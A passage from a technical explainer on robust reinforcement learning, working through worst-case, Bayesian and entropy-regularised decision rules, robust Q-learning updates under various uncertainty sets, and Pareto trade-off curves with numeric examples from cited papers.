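| Percentile | if β > (1 − 0.1/δ) / 2 | if β > 1/3 |
| CVaR | if β > 1 − 0.1/δ | if β > 2/3 |
| Minimax regret | with probability (δ + 0.1) / 2δ | with probability 2/3 |
| Expected value | always | always |

When transition probabilities are uncertain, planning with the mean model can give the wrong expected return. If the machine that pays 1 per step while it works is equally likely to have a survival probability of 0.8 or 1, its expected return is 6.79. Using the average probability of 0.9 would give 5.26.

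Bayesians object that worst-case rules discard information in the data about how likely each possibility is. Suppose the risky action has paid 1 in twelve of twenty trials and 0 in the rest. Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of about 0.3 around the observed mean of 0.6, so a worst-case learner acts as if the true mean were 0.3. Someone who began with a uniform belief about the mean would now assign a probability of about 1 in 400 to a mean below 0.3, and 19 per cent to a mean below 0.5. Turning down an expected 0.59 for a certain 0.5 then looks hard to justify, unless a low reward would do harm that the reward function leaves out.

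Bayesian planning also avoids a bias called the optimiser's curse. Suppose two slot machines each pay 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If an agent tries each once, the higher of the two observed payouts is 0.75 on average, but each machine's true average is 0.5, so an agent that trusts the higher figure will usually be disappointed. Lobo and colleagues prove that a policy chosen to maximise the expected return under the updated belief brings no disappointment on average. In their test on a small problem with five states, three actions and 100 observations, planning with observed frequencies produced returns consistently below the forecast, and the Bayesian objective removed the shortfall.

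But the theorem averages over models drawn from the planner's own prior, and critics dispute that prior. A designer who began as if the risky action had already succeeded in two of ten trials would have a mean of 14/30, or 0.47, after the same twenty observations, and would choose the safe action. If nobody has a reason to prefer either prior, the Bayesian answer depends on an arbitrary choice. After 200 trials with the same success rate, both designers would take the risky action, but so would the worst-case learner, which needs only 185 trials. The dispute matters most when data are scarce or come from a different environment.

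A percentile guarantee needs no prior if it is defined by how often the method works over repeated datasets. Behzadian and colleagues consider this a viable alternative when a good prior is hard to construct, but warn that it may require too much data to give useful guarantees.

A designer may also be between having a single prior and having none, able to assign probabilities to some features of a problem but not to others. Economists call uncertainty without assigned probabilities Knightian uncertainty. A result by Lobo and colleagues implies that CVaR is the lowest expected return over all beliefs that multiply the prior probability of any model by at most 1/β, so it suits a designer who has a rough prior and doubts it. Infra-Bayesian agents generalise this idea by maximising the lowest expected return over a set of beliefs.

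### What an entropy bonus protects against

Many reinforcement learning methods reward the agent for acting randomly, mainly to keep it exploring. The usual bonus is the entropy of the policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses evenly among n actions. Maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to following a worst-case rule.

Take a single state with rewards r(a) and a bonus of weight τ. Suppose nature may add a change Δ(a) to each reward, as long as

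Σ exp(−Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

To find the worst case, write z(a) for exp(−Δ(a)/τ), so that Δ(a) = −τ ln z(a). The numbers z(a) are positive and sum to at most 1. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, any policy that gives each action some probability satisfies

Σ π(a) ln[z(a)/π(a)] ≤ Σ π(a)[z(a)/π(a) − 1] = Σ z(a) − 1 ≤ 0.

Multiplying by −τ and rearranging gives Σ π(a) Δ(a) ≥ τH(π). Nature reaches this bound by setting z(a) = π(a), which means Δ(a) = −τ ln π(a). The lowest expected reward that nature can impose is therefore Σ π(a) r(a) + τH(π), which is the objective with the entropy bonus. If there are many states, the same argument applies in each one.

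The best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). With τ = 0.1, the agent takes the risky action 73 per cent of the time and the safe one otherwise. The worst-case change in rewards raises the risky reward by 0.03 and the safe one by 0.13, which brings both to 0.63. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves for a broad class of bonuses and penalties that the resulting policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. The result is weak in this example because both actions have the same worst-case reward, so any policy is optimal for it.

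Nature must increase both rewards here. If the terms exp(−Δ(a)/τ) sum to at most 1, each must be below 1, so every Δ(a) is positive and nature cannot leave the rewards unchanged. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) therefore warn in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) replaces the bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, which gives a more useful guarantee. The constraint becomes Σ π₀(a) exp(−Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1, which lets nature leave the rewards unchanged or lower some of them. If π₀ chooses evenly among n actions, the new objective is lower than the old one by the constant τ ln n, so the agent behaves as before. In the example, nature now lowers the risky reward by 0.04 and raises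 the safe one by 0.06, and the agent's guarantee is 0.56.

Even this set leaves out the danger in the example, that the risky mean could be 0.3 while the safe reward stays at 0.5. With an even reference policy, the set allows one reward to fall only if the other rises, whatever τ is. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes larger sets with an extra budget ε, but the budget lowers every policy's guarantee by ε, so the best policy stays the same. At τ = 0.1, covering a risky mean of 0.3 requires an ε of about 0.24, which lowers the guarantee to 0.33, while the safe action guarantees 0.5. An agent with an entropy bonus will never take the safe action more than half of the time here, because the bonus does not distinguish a known reward from an uncertain one.

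*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows how to derive the correct penalty on the policy when the reward sets are separate for each state. The penalty is the largest expected loss that any reward in the set can cause. In the example it is 0.3q, and subtracting it from the nominal reward of 0.5 + 0.1q gives the worst-case value, 0.5 − 0.2q. One can also keep the entropy bonus and change the reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) proves that for any set of rewards, some single reward leads an entropy-maximising agent to a robust policy. The paper constructs this reward from the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so one has to solve the robust problem first.

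Entropy bonuses help in experiments, mostly by teaching the agent several ways to do a task. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. With small displacements, agents with and without the bonus succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. The agent trained with the bonus also did best under the worst-case rewards from the theory, but this is weaker evidence of robustness to unforeseen errors, because the expected return under those rewards is the entropy objective itself.

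Ashlag and colleagues compared the usual bonus with a bonus for spreading visits across states. They set each bonus as high as they could while losing less than 5 per cent of nominal performance. The agent with the state bonus did best when a large wall blocked part of a maze. When small obstacles were scattered everywhere, both bonuses helped and the usual bonus did slightly better. How much the state bonus helped depended on having enough runs to estimate how the agent's visits were spread. With too few runs, robustness fell while nominal performance hardly changed, so a designer who measured only nominal performance would not notice the drop in robustness.

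*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports a different benefit of an entropy bonus in problems where the agent must avoid failure. The most likely path stays away from the constraints because states close to failure leave fewer usable actions. This distance protects the agent against noise in its own actions, and it increases with τ.

A bonus for keeping options open can also lead the agent to worse results. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that build proteins and other objects piece by piece. With k actions available, the bonus can raise a state's value by up to τ ln k above that of its best action, and these increases add up over the steps. An agent that has already built an excellent short sequence may keep extending it, because the number of mediocre longer sequences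 grows exponentially with length.

A bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions cannot replace robustness to uncertain transitions. To prove this, Ashlag and colleagues consider the case where every reward is the same. Changing the transitions then cannot change the return, so the correct penalty is zero for every policy. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, it would have to be zero for all other rewards too. They also show that an entropy bonus can worsen CVaR over runs by any amount, since it does not favour paths with predictable returns. For uncertain transitions, Derman and colleagues derive a penalty that depends on the values of the states the agent might reach, so using it changes how the agent computes those values.

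## Changing the value update to make a learner robust

An ordinary learner corrects one table entry at a time, so it cannot compare whole policies the way the objectives above require. To be robust, it needs a worst case that it can compute at a single step, and sa-rectangular sets supply one. For such a set, the best worst-case values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′).

The minimum is over the distributions p that the uncertainty set allows after action a in state s, and V(s′) is again the largest Q-value in s′. Only the minimum differs from the ordinary equation.

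When each reward varies independently within an interval, the learner only has to subtract the interval's radius from that reward. Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because the worst transition depends on values that the learner is still estimating. The update rules below differ mainly in which changes to the transitions they allow.

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose the agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue. Continuing gives no immediate reward and leads to a good state worth 2 with probability 0.9 or a bad state worth −5 with probability 0.1, so the next state is worth 1.3 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth 1.17, and an ordinary learner continues. But if the true probability of the bad state is above 12.7 per cent instead of 10, the average value of the next state falls below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and stopping is better.

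Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a counterpart to Q-learning that minimises the worst-case total cost. In terms of rewards, the update is

new Q(s, a) = min{old Q(s, a), r + γV(s′)}.

The entries start high and can only fall. The first time the agent lands in the bad state, the value of going on drops to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and no number of good outcomes can raise it. The rule doesn't need a radius or probabilities, because it assumes the worst outcome that can occur. It therefore treats known randomness the same way as unknown probabilities, so an agent that has landed in the bad state once would refuse to go on even if it knew that the state's probability was one in a million.

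Heger's rule gives no protection until the agent meets the bad state. Before that, the entry settles at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is above the ordinary value. After 20 tries, there is still a 12 per cent chance that the agent has seen only good outcomes.

Karakoulas, in *Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning*, described this minimax criterion as the most risk-averse strategy and used a less risk-averse one, φ times the mean minus (1 − φ) times the variance. Applied to the discounted next value in the example, that score is higher for going on only if φ is above about 0.95. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* likewise calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

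Another group of rules assumes that the agent may lose control of its own actions. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, had power grids and communication networks in mind, where an attacker might take over a component. If this happens with probability κ, and the attacker then picks the agent's worst action, the value of the next state is

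(1 − κ) max Q(s′, a) + κ min Q(s′, a).

Klima and colleagues compare this rule to β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003 and which also blends the values of the best and worst next actions. Their κ operator is more general because it averages over any list of possible controllers, so a designer can replace the attacker with a random fault. The agent can prepare for an attack without experiencing one, but it has to know or estimate κ.

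This blend has no effect in the stop-or-go-on problem, where the agent has no further choices after reaching the good or the bad state, so going on is worth 1.17 for every κ. But suppose the good state offers two actions, worth 2 and −5. Its value under the blend is 2 − 7κ, so the average next value is 1.3 − 6.3κ, and the agent should stop if κ exceeds 3 per cent. The blend therefore protects against bad transitions only to the extent that bad actions happen to lead to similar results.

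The contamination rule attacks the transitions directly. With probability 1 − ε the next state comes from the nominal model, and with probability ε nature sends the agent to any state it likes. The target is

r + γ[(1 − ε)V(s′) + ε V_min],

where V_min is the lowest value of any state. In the example, V_min is −5, so going on is worth 0.9(1.3 − 6.3ε). About 3 per cent contamination is enough to bring this down to 1 and reverse the choice.

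The contamination rule partly works by making the learner discount future rewards more heavily. The term γεV_min is the same for every state and action, so it cannot change which policy is best in a task that never ends. There, the robust learner behaves exactly like an ordinary learner with the smaller discount factor (1 − ε)γ. In a task that the agent can end, the term matters because stopping avoids it. With ε at 3 per cent, the smaller discount factor alone would make continuing worth 1.13, still more than stopping. The possible jump to the bad state removes the remaining 0.13.

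### Sets based on distance

The other common rules use a measure of distance between probability distributions and allow any distribution within a given radius of the nominal one.

Total-variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of σ, the worst case moves a probability of σ from the best next states to the worst one. In the example, the average next value falls by 7σ, and the agent stops once σ exceeds 0.027. The contamination rule has a slightly higher threshold because it takes probability from every outcome, including the bad one, in proportion to its probability.

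The chi-square distance of a distribution p from the nominal distribution p₀ is Σ (p − p₀)² / p₀. For a small radius ρ, the worst-case average is the nominal average minus √ρ times the standard deviation of the next value. In the example, that standard deviation is 2.1, and the agent stops once ρ exceeds 0.0081.

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the states are. Moving probability m over a distance d adds m × d to the total, which nature must keep within η. If the good and bad states are 1 apart, the average next value falls by 7η, the same as for total variation. If they are 10 apart, it falls by 0.7η.

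| Rule | What nature may do | Average next value | Agent stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 1.3 | never |
| Lowest outcome | pick any outcome that can occur | −5 | always |
| Best and worst action | choose the next action with probability κ | 1.3 | never |
| Contamination | pick any state with probability ε | 1.3 − 6.3ε | ε > 0.030 |
| Total variation | move probability σ to any state | 1.3 − 7σ | σ > 0.027 |
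| Chi-square | reweight the outcomes that can occur | 1.3 − 2.1√ρ | ρ > 0.0081 |
| Wasserstein | move probability at a cost that rises with distance | 1.3 − 7η/d | η/d > 0.027 |

The four thresholds in the lower half of the table all correspond to a 12.7 per cent probability of the bad state. With only two outcomes, these sets differ only in the units used to measure their size. How well the designer knows the 10 per cent figure matters more than which set is chosen, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius below 0.027 only after about 2,500 observations.

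The sets differ more when a bad outcome is missing from the data. Suppose going on has always led to the good state, so the nominal probability of the bad state is 0. The value of going on is then still 1.8 under a chi-square set of any radius, because the set can only reweight outcomes that have a positive nominal probability. Under contamination, total variation or Wasserstein distance, the worst case can still include a move to the bad state. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, recommend Wasserstein sets for this reason when the nominal model comes from past observations and new outcomes may occur. A designer who is sure which outcomes are possible can do better with a set that excludes the rest, such as one based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also only reweights outcomes.

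### Estimating the worst case from nominal samples

During training, the agent gathers its data in a simulator or in the environment as it normally runs, so each next state it observes is drawn from the nominal probabilities. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual target r + γV(s′) is therefore right on average for the ordinary Bellman equation but generally wrong for the robust one. The learner must estimate its returns under a worst-case distribution from which it has no samples, and that distribution changes with the value estimates.

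For contamination there is no difficulty, because V_min can be read straight from the table and the rest of the target is an ordinary sample. The distance-based sets need a dual formula, which replaces the minimum over all allowed distributions with a maximum over a single number. For total variation, the worst-case average next value equals

max over c of { E[min(V(s′), c)] − σ(c − V_min) },

where the expectation E uses the nominal probabilities. The number c caps the value of the best next states, and the second term charges for the probability that nature moves to the worst one. In the example the best cap is c = 2, which gives 1.3 − 7σ as before. For a fixed c, one nominal sample gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation. Any c between the lowest and highest values also gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice of cap makes the learner too cautious but not too bold.

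The chi-square formula is harder to use because it contains a standard deviation, which the agent can't estimate from one sample and estimates poorly from two. If the agent goes on twice and computes the usual sample standard deviation, it gets 0 whenever both outcomes are the same, which happens 82 per cent of the time. The estimate averages 0.89 instead of 2.1, so the safety margin would be less than half as large as it should be. An earlier method by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem by learning the dual variable gradually alongside the Q-values. According to Jiao and Li, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning's shrinks with the square root, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps instead of a hundred.

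Jiao and Li avoid the dual variable by editing the samples. When the agent lands in a state whose value is above a threshold, their algorithm sometimes replaces that state with a fixed bad one and then makes an ordinary update. In the example with σ = 0.02, treating one in 45 visits to the good state as a visit to the bad state produces exactly the worst-case probabilities. The algorithm uses value estimates from an earlier stage of training to decide which states to replace, so that errors in the current estimates don't affect the choice.

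For Wasserstein sets, Neufeld and Sester use the dual formula

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[min over y of (V(y) + λ d(s′, y))] − λη }.

Here λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each next state s′, the formula uses the state y with the lowest sum of its value to the agent and the penalty for moving there from s′. With the two states a distance of 1 apart, the best λ is 7, where the penalty for moving from the good state to the bad one equals the value lost. The formula then gives 1.3 − 7η. At every step the algorithm finds λ with a numerical solver that uses the nominal transition probabilities, so the designer has to supply a model, unlike in ordinary Q-learning.

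### FrozenLake and invalid probabilities

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, designed a robust update that needs no nominal model. They describe the uncertainty as a set U of changes x to the transition probabilities, with the entries of each x summing to zero. The target becomes

r + γV(s′) + γ min Σ x(y) V(y),

where the minimum runs over the changes x in U and the sum over all states y. The observed next state takes care of the nominal average, and the learner computes the last term from its table alone.

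The weakness of this rule is that the learner cannot check whether a change leads to valid probabilities. Suppose an action always leads to the bad state, worth −5, and U allows changes of Euclidean length 0.1. The rule then raises the probability of the bad state to 1.07 and lowers that of the good state to −0.07, which gives an average next value of −5.5, lower than the value of any state in the problem.

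Roy and colleagues measure this excess by β, the greatest distance from a change in U to the nearest valid one. They prove that the table converges if γ(1 + β) < 1, with a relative error of at most γβ / (1 − γ(1 + β)). With γ = 0.9, this bound rises from 10 per cent at β = 0.01 to 82 per cent at β = 0.05, and above β = 0.11 there is no guarantee. If every change in U is valid, β is zero and the table converges to the exact robust values.

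Roy and colleagues compared the robust and ordinary versions on several standard test problems, including FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. To create a mismatch between training and testing, they sent the agent to a random state after each action with probability 0.1 on the small grid and 0.01 or 0.1 on the 8 × 8 grid, then scored the learned tables in the true environment. They report that robust Q-learning outperformed ordinary Q-learning, but that it got worse once U extended beyond valid probabilities, as the role of β in the theorem would suggest.

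The decline is hard to avoid in a grid. From any square the agent can reach only a few others in one step, so most nominal probabilities are zero or close to it, and even a small U includes changes that make some of them negative. The improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Roy's group chose the size of U by cross-validation and compared the best robust learner with the ordinary one, which had no such setting to tune. The average score varied erratically with the size of U, which they attributed to small samples.

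### Coin tosses, stock levels and share prices

Neufeld and Sester tested their rule on a game with ten coins. The agent sees how many came up heads and can bet that the next toss will give more or fewer heads, or sit out. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong or the number stays the same. The nominal model has fair coins. After 50,000 training steps, the ordinary learner bet in every state except five heads. The robust learner with a radius of 0.5 sat out when there were between three and seven heads. With a radius of 1, it sat out between two and eight, and with a radius of 2, it never played.

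They then played each policy for 100,000 rounds with coins of varying bias. The table gives the total profits for probabilities of heads up to 0.5. The profits above 0.5 are nearly a mirror image.

| Probability of heads | Ordinary | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
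| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |

The ordinary learner earned more when the probability of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robust learners earned more when the coins were more biased. But the radii do not match the biases at which they help. A radius of 1 covers exactly this range of 0.4 to 0.6, where the ordinary learner earned at least five times as much. The learner with radius 1 earned more than the ordinary learner only with coins outside that range.

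This happens because the set contains many distributions that no coin could produce, and nature can pick a different one for each state. A bet on more heads after a toss with three wins 83 per cent of the time with fair coins, and 73 per cent with the least favourable coins that a radius of 0.5 covers. But within the same radius, nature can shift probability from four and five heads to exactly three, which cuts the chance of winning to 48 per cent. The learner then sits out, although no coin in its set would make the bet a bad one.

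A second test used an inventory problem from earlier work on Kullback-Leibler sets. The ordinary policy restocks to eight units when two or fewer are left. The Kullback-Leibler policy restocks to seven when four or fewer are left. Neufeld and Sester's policy, with a radius of 1, restocks to eight when one or none is left and orders five more when two or three are left. It had lower costs than the Kullback-Leibler policy at all but two settings of the demand distortion. The comparison reflects the particular radii as much as the kinds of set, since a radius in one measure has no exact equivalent in the other.

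In the third test the learners predicted whether Apple's share price would rise or fall the next day, and whether by more or less than 1 per cent. They trained on 2,200 daily returns from 2010 to 2018 and were tested on the following months, when large moves were more common. The robust learner was right 28.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary learner 23.4 per cent. Always predicting the most common class from the training data was right 21.3 per cent of the time. These percentages match 27, 22 and 20 correct answers out of 94, so the robust learner's lead over the ordinary one is five predictions and could easily be luck.

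### Learning from a short list of models

The coin game is a reason to give nature fewer options. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) lets the designer list a few candidate models, each with its own simulator. At each step, the algorithm uses the current Q-table to find the candidate with the lowest expected target, draws the next state from that candidate's simulator and makes an ordinary update. The candidates can come from rival estimation methods or from stress scenarios, and they need not surround a nominal model.

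They trained one learner on coins whose probability of heads was 0.5 or 0.6, and another on coins where it was 0.5 or 0.3. The profits are again for 100,000 rounds.

| Probability of heads | Ordinary | Prepared for 0.5 and 0.6 | Prepared for 0.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −521 | −4,283 | 21,051 |
| 0.4 | 23,175 | 15,161 | 24,613 |
| 0.5 | 35,244 | 30,484 | 22,998 |
| 0.6 | 23,227 | 29,857 | 11,715 |
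| 0.7 | −1,387 | 13,212 | −4,984 |

The learner prepared for 0.6 differs from the ordinary one only in sitting out after six heads. If the coins stay the same throughout, its cost of robustness is 4,760 and the protection gained is 6,630. For the learner prepared for 0.3, the figures are 12,246 and 21,572. Both learners gain much more protection relative to this cost than a Wasserstein set gives, but that depends on guessing the direction of the error correctly. When the probability of heads is 0.7, the learner prepared for 0.3 loses more than the ordinary one.

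Sester and Decker also trained a learner on a Wasserstein set of radius 2. It earned 9,925 with fair coins by betting in six of the eleven states. This cannot be the best worst-case policy for that set, because even the safest bet, on more than zero heads, wins only 48 per cent of the time in the worst case. The exact solution is therefore never to play, as Neufeld and Sester's learner found. The comparison between the two kinds of set thus makes the Wasserstein learner look less cautious than it should be in theory.

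The same algorithm can approximate larger sets by listing many of their members, but the lists grow quickly. For the eleven states of the coin game, there are 184,756 distributions whose probabilities are all multiples of one tenth.

In a test on the shares of several large US companies, the candidates were simulators built from all the training data and from three extreme periods: the most volatile, the strongest rise and the steepest fall. The agent earned 1 for each correct position and lost 1 for each incorrect one, minus a charge for changing position. In a test period with more falling days than rising ones, the robust learner averaged 0.0005 per trade, while an ordinary learner trained on all the data averaged −0.040. In two periods with more rising days, the robust learner averaged 0.017 and 0.007, less than half as much as the ordinary learner's 0.047 and 0.056. Holding the shares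 made about 0.1 in those periods.

### Convergence and sample needs

Neufeld and Sester prove that the table in their algorithm converges with probability 1 to the exact robust values, and Sester and Decker prove the same for theirs. The conditions are essentially those that Watkins and Dayan set for ordinary Q-learning. Klima and colleagues also prove convergence for a fixed κ, and show that the converged values approach the ordinary Q-values as κ goes to zero.

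For Wasserstein sets, the loss in return from using a robust policy also has a limit. Neufeld and Sester show that if the true model is in the set and its transitions do not change too sharply between states and actions, the best return in the true model exceeds the best worst-case value by at most a constant times the radius. The robust policy earns at least this worst-case value in the true model, so the same limit applies to its regret.

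Sester and Decker also state a bound on the table's error that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the least-visited pair, and they apply it to the learning rate 1/(t + 1). For that learning rate, the bound cannot be right when the discount factor is large. Suppose every reward is 0 and every entry starts at 1, so the correct value is 0. With γ = 0.9, each update moves an entry only a tenth as far toward 0 as the learning rate alone would, and after a million updates the entries are still above 0.2. This does not affect the convergence theorem, and the experiments used a learning rate that shrinks more slowly.

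Jiao and Li give the strongest result on sample needs, for total-variation sets and a learner that sees one long run of experience under a fixed policy. To bring every entry within h of its robust value, their algorithm needs at most about

1 / (μh²(1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ}) + t_mix / (μ(1 − γ))

observations, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here μ is the share of time that the run spends on its rarest state-action pair, and t_mix measures how long the run takes to forget where it started. The corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning has (1 − γ)⁴ in the first term, so the robust bound is never larger. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, its first term is ten times smaller.

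A robust objective can need less data than the ordinary one, even though it is harder, because its values can span a narrower range, which takes fewer samples to estimate. A total-variation set always lets nature send the agent to the worst state with probability σ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state can therefore be worth more than 1/σ above the worst one, whatever the discount factor γ. At σ = 0.1 the values span at most 10, whereas ordinary values at γ = 0.99 can span up to 100. The range is narrower because the robust objective gives less weight to the distant future, as in the contamination rule.

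Learning a model first and then planning with it can reduce the number of samples needed even further, multiplying it by 1 − γ. An earlier proof shows that ordinary Q-learning cannot achieve this reduction, and Jiao and Li think the same is true of robust Q-learning. However, Q-learning uses less memory. With 1,000 states and four actions, it stores a few thousand numbers, while a full transition model stores four million. For chi-square sets, the best earlier bound for learning from a single run grows with the ninth power of 1/μ. Jiao and Li's bound grows with the first power, but it applies to different sets.

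All these guarantees require μ to be above zero. A fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state ensures this, but a robust learner that picks its own actions may stop visiting states to which it assigns low value.

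## Computing the whole trade-off curve

For most of the robust learners in the previous section, the designer must choose a setting, such as a radius or a probability of attack, before training. If the resulting policy is too cautious or too fragile, the designer has to change the setting and train again. For problems with known transitions and uncertain rewards, Xu and Mannor showed in 2006 how to compute every worthwhile compromise between nominal performance P(π) and worst-case value R(π) in a single run.

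### Efficient policies

A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy does at least as well on both P and R and better on one of them. The trade-off curve consists of the pairs (P, R) that efficient policies achieve. One end has the best nominal performance and the other has the best worst-case value.

To find these policies, Xu and Mannor maximise

λP(π) + (1 − λ)R(π), with λ between 0 and 1.

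This is the weighted sum from the discussion of objectives, with λ in place of w. Any policy that maximises it for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient, because a policy that was better on one score and no worse on the other would have a higher sum.

Conversely, every efficient policy maximises the weighted sum for some λ. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. Its nominal performance is the average of the two. Its worst-case value is at least the average, because the same reward function applies to both policies and may not be the worst one for each. The curve therefore has no inward bend where maximising the weighted sum could miss an efficient policy.

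At λ = 0 and λ = 1 only one score counts, and the designer has to break ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example with uncertain transitions. One action reaches a rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and another reaches it with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so the two actions tie on worst-case performance, although the second is better for every other ξ. Xu and Mannor's algorithm would pick the tied policy with the best nominal performance. Abate and colleagues set the stricter condition that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one.

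### The parametric linear program

Suppose the possible rewards in state s are all the vectors r_s that satisfy C_s r_s ≥ d_s, and the rewards in one state do not restrict those in another. Let μ_s be the vector of state-action frequencies for state s. Nature then minimises μ_s · r_s, and linear programming duality turns this minimum into a maximum:

min { μ_s · r_s : C_s r_s ≥ d_s } = max { d_s · y_s : C_sᵀ y_s = μ_s, y_s ≥ 0 }.

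The new vector y_s has one entry for each constraint on the rewards. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with reward 0.5 and a risky action whose mean reward m lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The constraints on m are m ≥ 0.3 and −m ≥ −0.9. If the agent takes the risky action with probability q, then y₁ − y₂ must equal q, and the largest possible value of 0.3y₁ − 0.9y₂ is 0.3q, which is what the risky action contributes in the worst case.

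Since the agent is maximising as well, the two problems merge into one linear program:

maximise λ Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) + (1 − λ) Σ d_s · y_s
subject to the flow equations, C_sᵀ y_s = μ_s for every state s, and μ, y ≥ 0.

Here r(s, a) is the nominal reward. The constraints do not involve λ, so the set of feasible solutions stays the same as λ changes. This set has flat sides and finitely many corners, and for every λ at least one corner is optimal. The algorithm moves from corner to corner, starting at the cautious end:

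1. Solve the program for λ = 0. If several solutions tie, take the one with the highest nominal performance.
2. For each edge that leads away from the current corner, compute how fast the nominal and worst-case terms change along it. If no edge raises the nominal term, stop.
3. Among the edges that raise the nominal term, pick the one with the highest ratio of nominal gain to worst-case loss.
4. Move to the corner at the other end, record it, and return to step 2.

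If moving to a new corner gains g in nominal performance and loses l in worst-case value, that corner is better when λ exceeds l / (g + l). In the example, moving from the safe action to the risky one gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so the agent switches at λ = 2/3, as before.

For any single policy, the weighted objective equals R(π) + λ[P(π) − R(π)], a straight line in λ. The optimal value is the highest of finitely many such lines, one for each corner, so it is piecewise linear. In the example, it is 0.5 up to λ = 2/3 and 0.3 + 0.3λ after that. The slope of each piece is P − R, the amount the policy could lose if the rewards were as bad as the set allows. The slope rises at every kink because a higher λ favors policies that are more exposed to error.

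Between consecutive kinks, the same policy stays optimal, so changing λ has no effect. At a kink, two policies tie, and just beyond it the agent switches from one to the other, often changing its behaviour in only one state. A designer who tunes λ by hand may therefore see no change over a wide range of λ and then a sudden switch. At the kink, the agent can also mix the two policies, and these mixtures form the segment of the trade-off curve between them.

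The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, says this almost never happens in practice. The designer can also let the rewards of different states depend on each other by listing K possible reward functions. The earlier program for that case maximised the worst-case value v, and maximising λP + (1 − λ)v instead gives the whole curve in the same way.

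### When to replace a worn machine

Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine whose condition h gets worse with use, from 1 when new to n when worn out. At each step the agent either pays a known cost to replace the machine with a new one or keeps it running. A running machine moves to the next condition with probability 0.9. In condition h the nominal running cost is √h − 1, and the true cost can be up to 2h/n higher or lower. The agent has to replace the machine when it reaches condition n.

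The nominally optimal policy has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The worst-case policy has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, each a change of about 12 per cent.

The published settings omit the replacement cost. Setting it to 3, with 19 decisions and an uncertainty of h/3, reproduces all four figures. (This uncertainty corresponds to n = 6, although Xu gives n as 7.) With these settings, the nominal policy usually replaces the machine in condition 4 or 5, and the worst-case policy in condition 3. The long-run average costs per step explain this difference.

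| Replace in condition | Nominal cost per step | Worst-case cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.67 |

The nominal running cost rises slowly with wear, so it hardly matters whether the agent waits for condition 4 or condition 5. But the possible error in that cost grows with each step of wear and is four times as large in condition 4 as in condition 1. The replacement cost is certain, so replacing early avoids the largest errors. If the possible error were 1 in every condition, the worst-case policy would still wait until condition 4 in the long run. Replacement comes earlier here because the uncertainty grows with wear.

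### Reading the curve

The same settings also give the costs for intermediate values of λ. The last column shows how much the worst-case cost falls for each unit of added nominal cost, compared with the row above.

| λ | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost | Saving per unit of nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.79 | 29.28 | – |
| 0.9 | 16.86 | 27.78 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 17.15 | 26.63 | 3.9 |
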